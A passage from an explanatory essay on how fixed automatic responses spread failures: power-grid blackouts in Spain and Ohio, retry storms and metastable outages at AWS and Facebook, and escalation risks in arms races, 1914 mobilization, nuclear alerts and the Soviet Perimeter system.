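The evidence about individual plants is incomplete. The panel's data came from many providers, and ENTSO-E does not guarantee that they are accurate or complete. The case for a voltage cascade therefore rests mainly on the order of events, the measured rise in voltage and the panel's simulations. Together these are strong evidence for the mechanism, but they cannot by themselves show whether a particular plant tripped correctly or too soon. Records of line outages, which researchers use to estimate branching ratios, would also miss much of this cascade, because most early disconnections were of generators rather than lines.

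### Why reactors and load shedding did not stop it

Connecting more reactors would have lowered the voltage, and Spain had plenty of unused reactor capacity. But operators had to notice the rise, decide which reactors to connect and switch them by hand, and the first large trip came 57 seconds after the rise began. For much of that time, the voltage on the main grid would not have looked alarming. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends switching reactors automatically.

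Spain and Portugal had an automatic last resort called load shedding. When the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect pumps and then blocks of customers, so that the remaining generators can meet the remaining demand. Both countries' schemes worked as designed, but they failed to stop the blackout because they were meant for a shortage of generation, and this cascade came from high voltage.

Load shedding can raise the voltage because the lines carry less power after customers are disconnected. Some of those customers also generate solar power, so a relay that disconnects a neighbourhood to reduce demand may remove generation too. The panel recommends schemes that account for this and respond to rapid changes in voltage.

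Euronews (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to phase out nuclear power, though the government and some experts reject the criticism. One common argument concerns inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. The panel's simulations show that more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe. More conventional plants might still have helped, because they can also control voltage. The simulations suggest that any help would have had to come from this control and not from the plants' spinning mass alone.

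Restarting the grid was difficult for some of the same reasons. In several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, engineers tried and failed to build small independent grids around local power plants, so power had to come from neighbouring areas. Solar generation that operators could not control made it hard to keep these small grids stable. Spain's high-voltage grid was fully back at about 4 a.m. the next day.

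### How much the operators' measures mattered

ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters that "there is no single cause," according to Euronews. The panel's briefing discusses eight contributing factors, including the lighter loading of the lines after the oscillations, the fixed settings of renewable plants, weak voltage support from conventional plants, manually operated reactors, and the narrow gap between Spain's operating limit and the plants' thresholds.

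The operators' measures used up some of the available margin, but the voltage was still within limits about ten minutes after the second oscillation ended, so their role differed from that of the bump that set off the two car alarms. The same measures would probably have been harmless if the plants had responded to the voltage. Leaving the oscillations alone would also have been risky. The measures seem to have been a precondition of the cascade, and the reduction in renewable output at 12:32 is more likely to have been its trigger.

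The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and its findings support arguments on both sides of the dispute between Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the companies that generate power. In the operator's favour, several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than the required 75% of the time, and some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. Even an operator that planned badly can have a good case against a plant that does not provide the voltage control it is required to provide.

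The generating companies can answer that the rules were poor. Renewable plants used a fixed ratio because the regulations required it. The requirements for conventional plants did not specify how they should respond to fast changes, and there was no financial penalty for missing the targets. The companies also did not decide to run reactors by hand or to let the grid reach 435 kV. Both arguments can be right, since a plant that followed its rules could still have made the cascade worse.

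### Failed alarms in Ohio, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States, the Midwest and Ontario. The cascade spread through overloaded lines and low voltages, whereas the Spanish blackout involved high voltages. It also developed slowly at first, which gave operators far more time than they had in Spain.

It began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in the company's control room stalled. Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, who had received too many alarms, FirstEnergy's operators now received none. They did not know that anything was wrong, because nothing in the system notified them that the alarm software had failed.

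When the company's main server failed at 2:41, another fixed rule made matters worse by automatically moving its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff received automatic messages about both failures and restarted the main server, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. When neighbouring companies and others called about problems on the lines, the operators discounted the reports because their own outdated information looked normal.

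Starting at 3:05, three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines tripped after touching overgrown trees, though the lines were carrying less than their rated load. Each trip moved power onto other lines, and smaller lines began to fail too. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that someone could still have averted the wider cascade until 4:05:57.

### When an overload looks like a short circuit

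At 4:05:57, another 345 kV line, Sammis–Star, tripped without touching anything. Its relay had calculated impedance, which is the voltage divided by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so impedance drops sharply.

Suppose the ratio of voltage to current is normally 1, and a short circuit far down the grid reduces it to 0.6. An overloaded line with 90% of its normal voltage and 150% of its normal current also has a ratio of 0.6, so a relay that measures only this ratio cannot distinguish the overload from the short circuit. On the Sammis–Star line, the voltage was low and the flow was above the line's emergency limit, so the relay disconnected the line, as its settings required.

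The settings that caused this were meant as a backup. These relays check for faults in three zones. They trip the line at once for a fault in zone 1, which covers most of the relay's own line. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the end of the line, and the relay waits briefly before acting. Zone 3 reaches much further, in case a relay elsewhere fails to clear a fault, and the relay normally waits one or two seconds. Because zone 3 reaches so far, it is the zone where the relay is most likely to treat an overload as a fault.

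Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 settings or on zone 2 settings that worked similarly. Some of the Michigan relays had no deliberate delay. The investigators believe that without these trips, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below them. One line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal load. With an extra 15 minutes or more, operators might have recognized the problem and disconnected some customers. The relays did not start the blackout, but they removed most of the time left to intervene.

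Once the lines across Ohio and Michigan had tripped, power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario to reach the cities that still needed it. More relays tripped, and by 4:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. The cascade stopped partly because surges weaken with distance and partly because denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed them. Some areas also separated from the unstable grid with enough generation to supply themselves. Automatic load shedding helped maintain power in most of New England.

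Load shedding was useful there because the area lacked generation. The investigators' modelling suggests that it might also have relieved the overloaded lines earlier, before the cascade left Ohio, if the north-east of the state had had relays that disconnected customers when the voltage fell. In Spain, where the voltage was too high, disconnecting customers would have been useless or harmful.

Relay settings matter at least as much as human failures in explaining why a problem in Ohio reached New York in the 2003 blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids, rejects explanations such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line, and blames the people and organisations responsible for them. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for tasks such as trimming trees, but it explains less well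 how the blackout spread.

### Data centres that leave together

Customers' equipment can also disconnect itself. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230 kV line, causing a short circuit. Stradford (2025), writing for the consultancy TRC, places the event in Virginia. About 1,500 MW of demand was then lost from the grid, although no utility had disconnected the data centres that accounted for it.

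NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces this to two rules that worked badly together. One rule set the line to reconnect automatically up to three times from each end, because many short circuits clear by themselves, for example when a fallen branch burns away. The failed device was still there, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

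Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running through such dips. Many switch back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some count the dips. These typically move to backup power after three dips within one minute and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

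Each rule is reasonable on its own. A line that reconnects quickly spares customers a long outage, and repeated dips are a fair sign that a data centre should stop relying on the grid. Longer waits between reconnection attempts could have avoided triggering the data-centre rule. The six dips came in three pairs, so with more than a minute between pairs, no one-minute period would have contained three dips. NERC advises grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they set up automatic reconnection.

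Losing so much demand left the grid with too much generation and lightly loaded lines. The frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 cycles per second, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 1.07 times its nominal level, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which supply reactive power. Nothing else tripped, so the chain did not grow into a cascade. But on Spain's 400 kV lines, 1.07 times the nominal voltage would be 428 kV, only 7 kV below the level at which some plants were allowed to disconnect.

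NERC published its review in January 2025. In a presentation that March, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) called the counting rule "3 strikes you're out" and listed telling the industry about it as one of NERC's next steps. NERC also assigned the subject to a task force on large loads and asked whether to register large customers or change its reliability standards to cover them. NERC (2026) announced a second review, about cryptocurrency-mining sites that reduce their demand when the voltage dips.

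Power Magazine reports that NERC's 2026 review of grid reliability counts two occasions in 2025 when data centres dropped more than 1,000 MW of demand, and many smaller ones. It attributes the pattern partly to companies copying the same design from site to site, which gives the sites identical thresholds for switching to batteries. Switching costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive, so an owner acting alone has little reason to choose a less sensitive setting.

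## Computer services: retries and automatic recovery

The computers inside a data centre also respond to one another by fixed rules. When someone opens an app, the phone sends a request to a server, which may send requests to several other servers before it answers. The program that sends a request, called the client, waits for a set time, called the timeout, and sends the request again if it has received no answer.

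Such retries usually help. If one request in a thousand goes missing at random, a single retry reduces the failures to about one in a million. But requests can also fail because the server is overloaded, and then every retry adds to the load. More requests time out, their clients resend them, and the server falls further behind. Engineers call this a retry storm. The retry is a predefined response, the timeout is its threshold, and the coupling is the queue that all the clients share.

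### How an overload outlasts its trigger

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Background work on the machine then reduces its capacity to 600. Suppose clients wait two seconds, ignore any answer that arrives later, and resend each request once.

At first the queue grows by 100 requests a second. If the interference ends after ten seconds, 1,000 requests are waiting, but none has waited as long as two seconds. The server then clears the queue in just over three seconds.

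If the interference lasts 20 seconds, the service does not recover. After 12 seconds, 1,200 requests are waiting, which is two seconds' work at the reduced capacity, so every request that arrives from then on times out before the server reaches it. The clients then resend their requests, and the load doubles to 1,400 requests a second. When the server regains its full capacity, about 6,200 requests are waiting and the queue is still growing by 400 a second. The server completes 1,000 requests a second, but every answer arrives too late, and this continues until somebody reduces the load.

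The overload lasts only because the server processes requests whose clients have stopped waiting. If it could skip those requests without using any processing time, it would complete 1,000 useful requests a second while only 700 new ones arrived, and the backlog would clear. A simple server cannot skip them because a request in its queue looks the same whether or not the client is still waiting.

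The branching ratio of such a system depends on how busy the server is. While the server keeps up, a request hardly ever triggers another. Once the wait exceeds the timeout, every new request triggers a retry. An engineer who measured the ratio on an ordinary day would find it close to zero and could not tell from it how the system would behave when overloaded.

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second on average and received 9.5. Clients waited nine seconds before retrying, up to three times. A 200-second spike of 20 requests a second filled the queue, which had still not emptied ten minutes after the spike ended. Without retries, a queue always drains if requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them. With half a request a second to spare, a queue of 100 would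 take about 200 seconds to empty.

### Metastable failures in practice

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) coined "metastable failure" for an overload that persists after its trigger has gone. They observe that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about such problems.

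Huang and colleagues calculate how low a service's load must be to rule out a metastable failure. If clients resend a request at most once, retries can at most double the load, so the server with a capacity of 1,000 always recovers if its normal load is below 500. With two retries the limit is 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. Most operators accept some risk, because keeping servers below half their capacity would require 40% more of them than running them at 70%.

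Services often accept far more requests than their databases could handle alone. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, might answer 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database. They time out, and because no answers come back, the cache can't refill. This loop can keep the service down even if no client retries.

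Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common the pattern was. They found 21 outages that seemed to fit and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's business of renting out computers and storage. Of the 21 public cases, more than half were sustained by retries, about 45% began with an engineer's error or an undetected bug, and about 35% involved a sudden rise in load. Staff cut the load directly in more than 55% of cases, for example by refusing some requests.

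These figures cover only outages that companies reported publicly, and many reports were vague, so the researchers had to use their judgement. The study is good evidence that metastable failures happen at many companies and can last for hours, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all outages they make up.

The Twitter case began when staff deliberately raised the load on a busy day as a test. As the queue grew, the service used more memory and spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory that a program no longer needs. This slowed the service, which made the queue longer. Staff had to cut the load several times before the success rate stopped falling, and the rate stayed below target until the service restarted.

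Operators have difficulty judging how many new requests to turn away. Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server on which three retries could quadruple the load. The rule that guarantees recovery would therefore limit new requests to 2.5 a second, but the simulated server recovered quickly when they were reduced from 9.5 to 8 a second. An operator who followed the rule would have turned away far more requests than necessary.

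Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom. They argue that the fault lies in how the parts interact, since each one reacts to a disturbance by trying to steady itself, which unsettles the others. They modelled a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, while clients resend unanswered requests every four steps. After a large enough surge, the backlog grew without limit.

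The model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues recovers if clients wait longer and longer between retries, or if the server handles new requests before retries. With the second change, the server can answer all 30 new requests immediately and still has capacity for five retries. The new requests then cause no further retries, and the backlog shrinks without turning customers away. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, a problem that an engineer looking only for overload might have missed.

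### Amazon's storage servers in April 2011

The most detailed accounts of such outages come from the companies that had them, which know their systems best but also want to reassure their customers.

AWS stores customers' data on virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps copies of each volume on more than one server. If a server loses contact with another that holds a copy of its data, it treats the other as failed and searches for space to make a new copy. This normally takes milliseconds. Meanwhile the customer cannot use the volume, so that the copies stay identical.

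At 12:47 a.m. on 21 April 2011, AWS was upgrading a network in its US East region. The upgrade required moving traffic from one main router to another, but the traffic went to a smaller backup network instead. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) explains that the backup could not handle the load, so many storage servers lost contact with all the others.

Staff reversed the change, which reconnected the servers. But the servers had already marked their partners as failed, and many began searching for space at once. They soon used up the free space, and the servers that had found none kept searching. About 13% of the volumes in the affected zone, one of several separate sites in the region, were stuck.

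The rule was suited to the failure of a few servers. If 10% of the space is free, the remaining servers can easily replace the copies lost when 1% of servers fail, but not when 20% fail at once. The network fault had not destroyed the old copies, so they still took up space while servers looked for room to make new ones. AWS said it would change the rule so that servers would concentrate on reconnecting to their old partners after a large interruption.

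The searching also exposed a bug that occasionally made a server crash when it closed many copying requests at once. Each crash left more volumes needing copies, and the additional searching made further crashes more likely.

The failure spread to other zones through the control plane, the software that manages volumes for the whole region. The control plane could process only a limited number of requests at a time. Requests to create volumes in the damaged zone took so long to time out that they used up this capacity, and the control plane began rejecting requests for healthy zones too. At 2:40 a.m. staff blocked the creation of volumes in the damaged zone, and the other zones recovered within ten minutes.

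By 5:30 the errors had returned. The crashing servers kept sending requests for the control plane to decide which copy of each volume was the main one, and retries added more requests. At 8:20 staff began cutting off all communication between the damaged servers and the control plane.

At 11:30, nearly 11 hours after the network change, the team found a way to stop the futile searching without blocking other messages that the servers needed. The team spent much of the intervention time building this control because none existed.

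The stuck volumes still needed space. AWS does not reuse a failed server until it has new copies of all the server's data, so staff had to move spare servers from elsewhere in the region and install them. The block on searching then made it harder for the old servers to use the new ones, and staff had to relax it gradually to avoid another storm. They started adding large amounts of space at about 2 a.m. on 22 April and had restored all but 2.2% of the volumes by 12:30 p.m. Work on the rest continued on 24 April, and AWS could not restore 0.07% of the volumes in a consistent state.

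Huang and colleagues list this outage as lasting 66.7 hours and sustained by retries. The retries spread the damage during the first morning, but much of the later delay came from the shortage of space and the slow work of reconnecting the control plane.

### Facebook's name servers in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook entered a command to check the available capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. A checking program should have blocked it but had a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

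Facebook's smaller sites run name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address that computers use. Each site announces to the rest of the internet how to reach its name servers, and automatically withdraws that announcement if it loses contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection and others can take over. When the whole backbone went down, every site withdrew its announcement at once, so nobody outside could find the name servers, even though they were still running. The market makers' pauses on 6 May 2010 also did harm because they happened simultaneously.

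Outsiders first noticed the failure of the name servers, but Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* points out that this was not the underlying cause. Facebook's apps would have failed anyway because they need the data centres. Losing the name servers did more to hinder the repair than to cause the outage, because many of the tools that engineers use to investigate outages depended on them. The engineers' usual remote access and its backup were also down, so Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes.

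Meanwhile, phones and computers around the world kept sending queries for Facebook's addresses. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the Packet Clearing House, an internet infrastructure organisation, saw a 40% increase in stray address queries, and that many other organisations had slow networks. The Stack compared the flood to a deliberate attack on the public servers that answer such queries. It was a retry storm, but the extra queries did not keep the backbone down, so no feedback loop prolonged the outage.

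A retry storm could still have hit Facebook itself when its services came back. The company feared that a sudden surge of traffic would cause new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have endangered equipment from electrical systems to caches. Facebook had practised recovery in drills that took whole regions offline, though never the entire backbone. Its engineers raised the load in a controlled way, and no further systemwide failure followed.

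### Amazon's recovery in October 2025

AWS had a much harder recovery on 20 October 2025. Two automated processes, rather than a human action, started the outage. They interfered with each other while updating address records and left an empty record for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services in the Northern Virginia region depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and staff had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But launches of new virtual machines, the rented computers that customers run on AWS's physical servers, did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m.

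A program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each one and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. AWS starts new virtual machines only on servers with a valid lease. The checks depend on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually ran out while it was unreachable. Virtual machines that were already running were not affected.

When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to restore leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure queued another attempt. AWS says the manager entered "congestive collapse" and could make no progress. This was a metastable failure, because the manager's own retries were enough to sustain it after the database fault was over.

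AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several measures, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the computers that ran the lease manager. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish in time. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. After the outage, AWS said it would add tests of how the lease manager recovers. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a way to predict when a service is vulnerable to such failures, using mathematical models, simulations and small-scale imitations of the service.

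Restoring the leases moved the overload to another system. Each new virtual machine needs network settings, which a program called Network Manager distributes. It now had to distribute all the changes that had built up overnight as well as those for machines that were just starting. By 6:21 it was falling behind, and customers' new machines could start without a working network connection.

A backlog like this can last for hours even without retries. Suppose a system can handle 100 changes a minute and normally receives 80. After a three-hour stoppage, 14,400 changes are waiting. The system can reduce that number by only 20 a minute, so it needs 12 hours to catch up. Unlike a metastable failure, the backlog eventually clears by itself.

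The late network settings then disrupted the system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines. The system checked new machines before their settings had fully arrived. Because checks failed and then passed again, it repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire zone. Some applications then had too few machines left for their load.

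At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the healthy equipment returned to service. Network Manager had caught up by 10:36, partly because staff had reduced its load. At 11:23 engineers began lifting the limits on customers' requests, and at 2:09 p.m. they turned the failover back on. During the four and a half hours it was off, it would not have moved traffic away from a zone that had really failed.

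## Military forces: alerts, mobilization and automated retaliation

AWS could turn off its automatic failover for four and a half hours because nobody was waiting to exploit the gap, but a general who suspends a standing order during a crisis may have a rival watching for his forces to relax.

Military preparations often look the same whether a country means to attack or to defend itself. A government that fears an attack may move troops to the border, send its submarines to sea and spread its bombers over more airfields so that one strike can't destroy them all, but a government planning an attack might do the same. Suppose two neighbours each have a standing order to answer every brigade that arrives at the border with two of their own. If one country sends a single brigade for an exercise, the other sends two, the first answers with four, and this soon continues until neither has any brigades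 left to send. Anything that lets each side see the other's troops, such as a satellite, a radar or a spy, couples the two orders.

In the historical cases, people approved most of the important steps. The disputes are mainly about how much choice they had left by then.

### Arms races and the fear of surprise

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known equations for this kind of loop in the 1930s. They describe military spending rather than troop movements. If *x* and *y* are the spending of two countries, then

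d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − α*x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − β*y* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and α and β measure how strongly the cost of its own forces holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that don't depend on the rival's weapons.

Spending settles down if αβ is greater than *kl*, and otherwise it keeps growing. If the first country permanently spends $1 billion more, the second eventually spends *l*/β billion more, which leads the first to add another *kl*/(αβ) billion. The additions shrink from round to round only if this last fraction, the loop gain, is below 1.

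Suppose each country raises its budget every year by 10 cents for every dollar the other spends, cuts it by 20 cents for every dollar it spends itself, and adds $5 billion because of old grievances. The loop gain is 0.25, and each country's budget settles at $50 billion a year. If both become more nervous and add 30 cents instead of 10, the gain is 2.25 and their budgets keep growing without limit.

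Richardson compared his equations with the combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increase grew almost in a straight line with the total, as the equations predict for an unstable race. However, this close fit rests on only four yearly increases, and many other explanations would also produce spending that rises faster each year. Richardson did not think such races were inevitable, and said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which is also a fair description of a predefined response.

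The American economist Thomas Schelling studied a much faster loop in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

Such fear is more likely to lead to an attack when a country has more to gain by going first. Suppose a country would lose 100 units of whatever it values if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. Attacking makes sense only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to attack. If both sides keep their missiles where a first strike could easily destroy them, striking first might reduce the loss to 10, and attacking would then make sense at any likelihood above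 10%. Each government also knows that the other is making this calculation. Weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, therefore make both sides safer by reducing the pressure to strike first.

### The railway timetables of 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual example of planners losing control of their own military plans. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made this case in *War by Timetable* (1969). Each great power needed thousands of trains to carry its reservists to the front, and staff officers had spent years working out the schedules. A country that started late risked having only half its army in place when it met a fully assembled enemy. Germany's plan was the most rigid. It assumed a war against France and Russia together and began with the seizure of Liège, a Belgian fortress city and railway junction, so mobilizing meant invading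 a neutral country within days.

On 28 July 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which Russia wanted to protect. Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it mobilized and declared war on Russia. France mobilized the same day. German troops marched into Belgium on 4 August, which brought Britain into the war. In Taylor's view, the statesmen had meant to threaten one another but started plans they could not stop.

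On 1 August 1914, after a misleading report that Britain might keep France out of the war, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. But Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the army's railway section, later argued in a book that the railways could have done it. The railway timetable may have been less of an obstacle than Moltke's unwillingness to change it.

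In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), the American historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed the view that mobilization plans dragged leaders into the war. He argued that the leaders fully understood what mobilization meant. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and the tsar both knew that a general mobilization would very probably lead to war with Germany. The tsar approved the order on 29 July and cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser. He approved it again the next day, when Sazonov persuaded him that war was coming anyway and that Russia had to be ready. On this account, the Russians mobilized because they expected war.

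Trachtenberg is more convincing about what the leaders knew. The tsar's cancelled mobilization order is hard to reconcile with a process that nobody could stop. A weaker version of Taylor's claim survives, because Russia could mobilize and then wait, while Germany had no plan for doing so. Fixed plans limited German leaders' choices, and the fear of being late made all sides decide sooner. But people made a fresh decision at each stage, so the July crisis was closer to a series of competitive decisions than to an automatic chain reaction.

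### Nuclear alerts that trigger alerts

Paul Bracken, an American political scientist, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that nuclear forces had brought back the danger of 1914 in a worse form. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union each had satellites, radars and listening posts to watch the other's forces, and command centres that could quickly raise the readiness of their own. Bracken argued that this had in effect joined the two sides' forces into one tightly coupled system. If one side put its bombers on alert, the other would see it and respond, and the first side would then see the response.

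A cascade of alerts can go no further than putting every unit at full readiness. Its main danger is that it changes how people read the next warning. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an officer who sees a warning can be 99.9% sure that it is false. At the height of a crisis, he might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred. The same warning would then be about 91% likely to be real. If a round of mutual alerts created the crisis, he may mistake a false alarm for an attack even though his reasoning is sound.

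In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, explained that the United States and the Soviet Union had both prepared to launch on warning, before enemy warheads landed, because their command posts and communication links were easier to destroy than their weapons. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Once staff had detected an attack, assessed it and briefed the US president, he would have only a few minutes to choose from a list of prepared options. The launch would still need his decision, but he would have far less time to intervene than power-grid operators in Ohio had before the 2003 blackout.

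In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, used the records of US nuclear forces to test Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the more hopeful view that well-run organisations can prevent such accidents. He found a series of close calls, even though the safety record of nuclear weapons looked excellent and should have supported the hopeful view. Several occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the alert itself created new ways for things to go wrong.

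On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

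Two days later, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American fighters, which carried nuclear missiles because of the alert, took off from Alaska to protect it, but the two groups never met.

Also on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites the incident as an example of a local action that nearly started a wider conflict. Earlier that week, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. After the shootdown, Kennedy decided to wait, though he said that further attacks on American planes should lead to air strikes on Cuba's missile sites. The United States avoided attacking Soviet troops only because the agreed response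 still needed his approval.

Sagan's cases are good evidence that a high alert creates hazards. They are weaker evidence for Bracken's loop, because most happened within one country's forces and none went back and forth between the two sides for more than a few steps.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer, and Soviet commanders raised the alert of some aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert in response, which stopped the escalation after one step. A secret review for the White House in 1990 concluded that this had been a lucky decision by people who did not know how worried Soviet leaders were. Historians still disagree about whether those leaders feared an attack, so the danger may have been smaller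 than the review suggested.

### False warnings that people stopped

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

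On 3 June 1980, displays at the US bomber command and the Pentagon showed first two incoming missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any pattern and differed between command posts, and the warning stations had detected nothing. A 46-cent computer chip had failed and was putting 2s into messages in place of zeros.

The third false warning occurred on the Soviet side on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system called Oko reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new technology and was certain that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles. He therefore treated the alert as a malfunction, although his orders required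 him to pass it on. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

In the two American cases, crews followed predefined procedures and took off or started their engines because of the warning alone. If this activity had gone on longer, Soviet observers could have seen some of it and raised their own alert. The irreversible steps needed a person's approval, which in 1979 and 1980 gave officers time to check the original sensors. That check is easy if someone has provided for it in advance. Petrov had no such confirmation and had to rely on his idea of how Americans would start a war.

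These three successes are weak evidence that people reliably catch such errors, because a record of a failure would probably not have survived. They are also too few to distinguish officers who reject 99% of false warnings from officers who reject 80%. If a serious false warning came once every ten years, the chance that at least one would get past an officer in 50 years would be about 5% at the higher rejection rate and 67% at the lower. That would not by itself start a war, because others above him would still have to believe the warning and act on it. All three warnings also came on days when nobody expected an attack, and Petrov's reasoning would have been harder to sustain during a crisis like the one in October 1962.

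### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Soviet planners worried that an American strike on Moscow might kill everyone who could order a response. In the mid-1980s, they put into service a system called Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West. Blair described it publicly in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In these accounts, Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation. Other equipment checked whether the links to the military leadership still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.

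Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call the Soviet Perimeter system a precedent for automating launch decisions. Most of the chain was automated, but in Blair's and Hoffman's accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. According to Hoffman, the designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. Much of this comes from interviews with people who worked on the system, since the documents remain secret.

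Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely in one respect, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait when a warning is doubtful instead of launching within minutes. The officers in the bunker, however, would have had very little information and strong reason to believe the worst. The system could also deter only an enemy that knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

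### From flash crash to flash war

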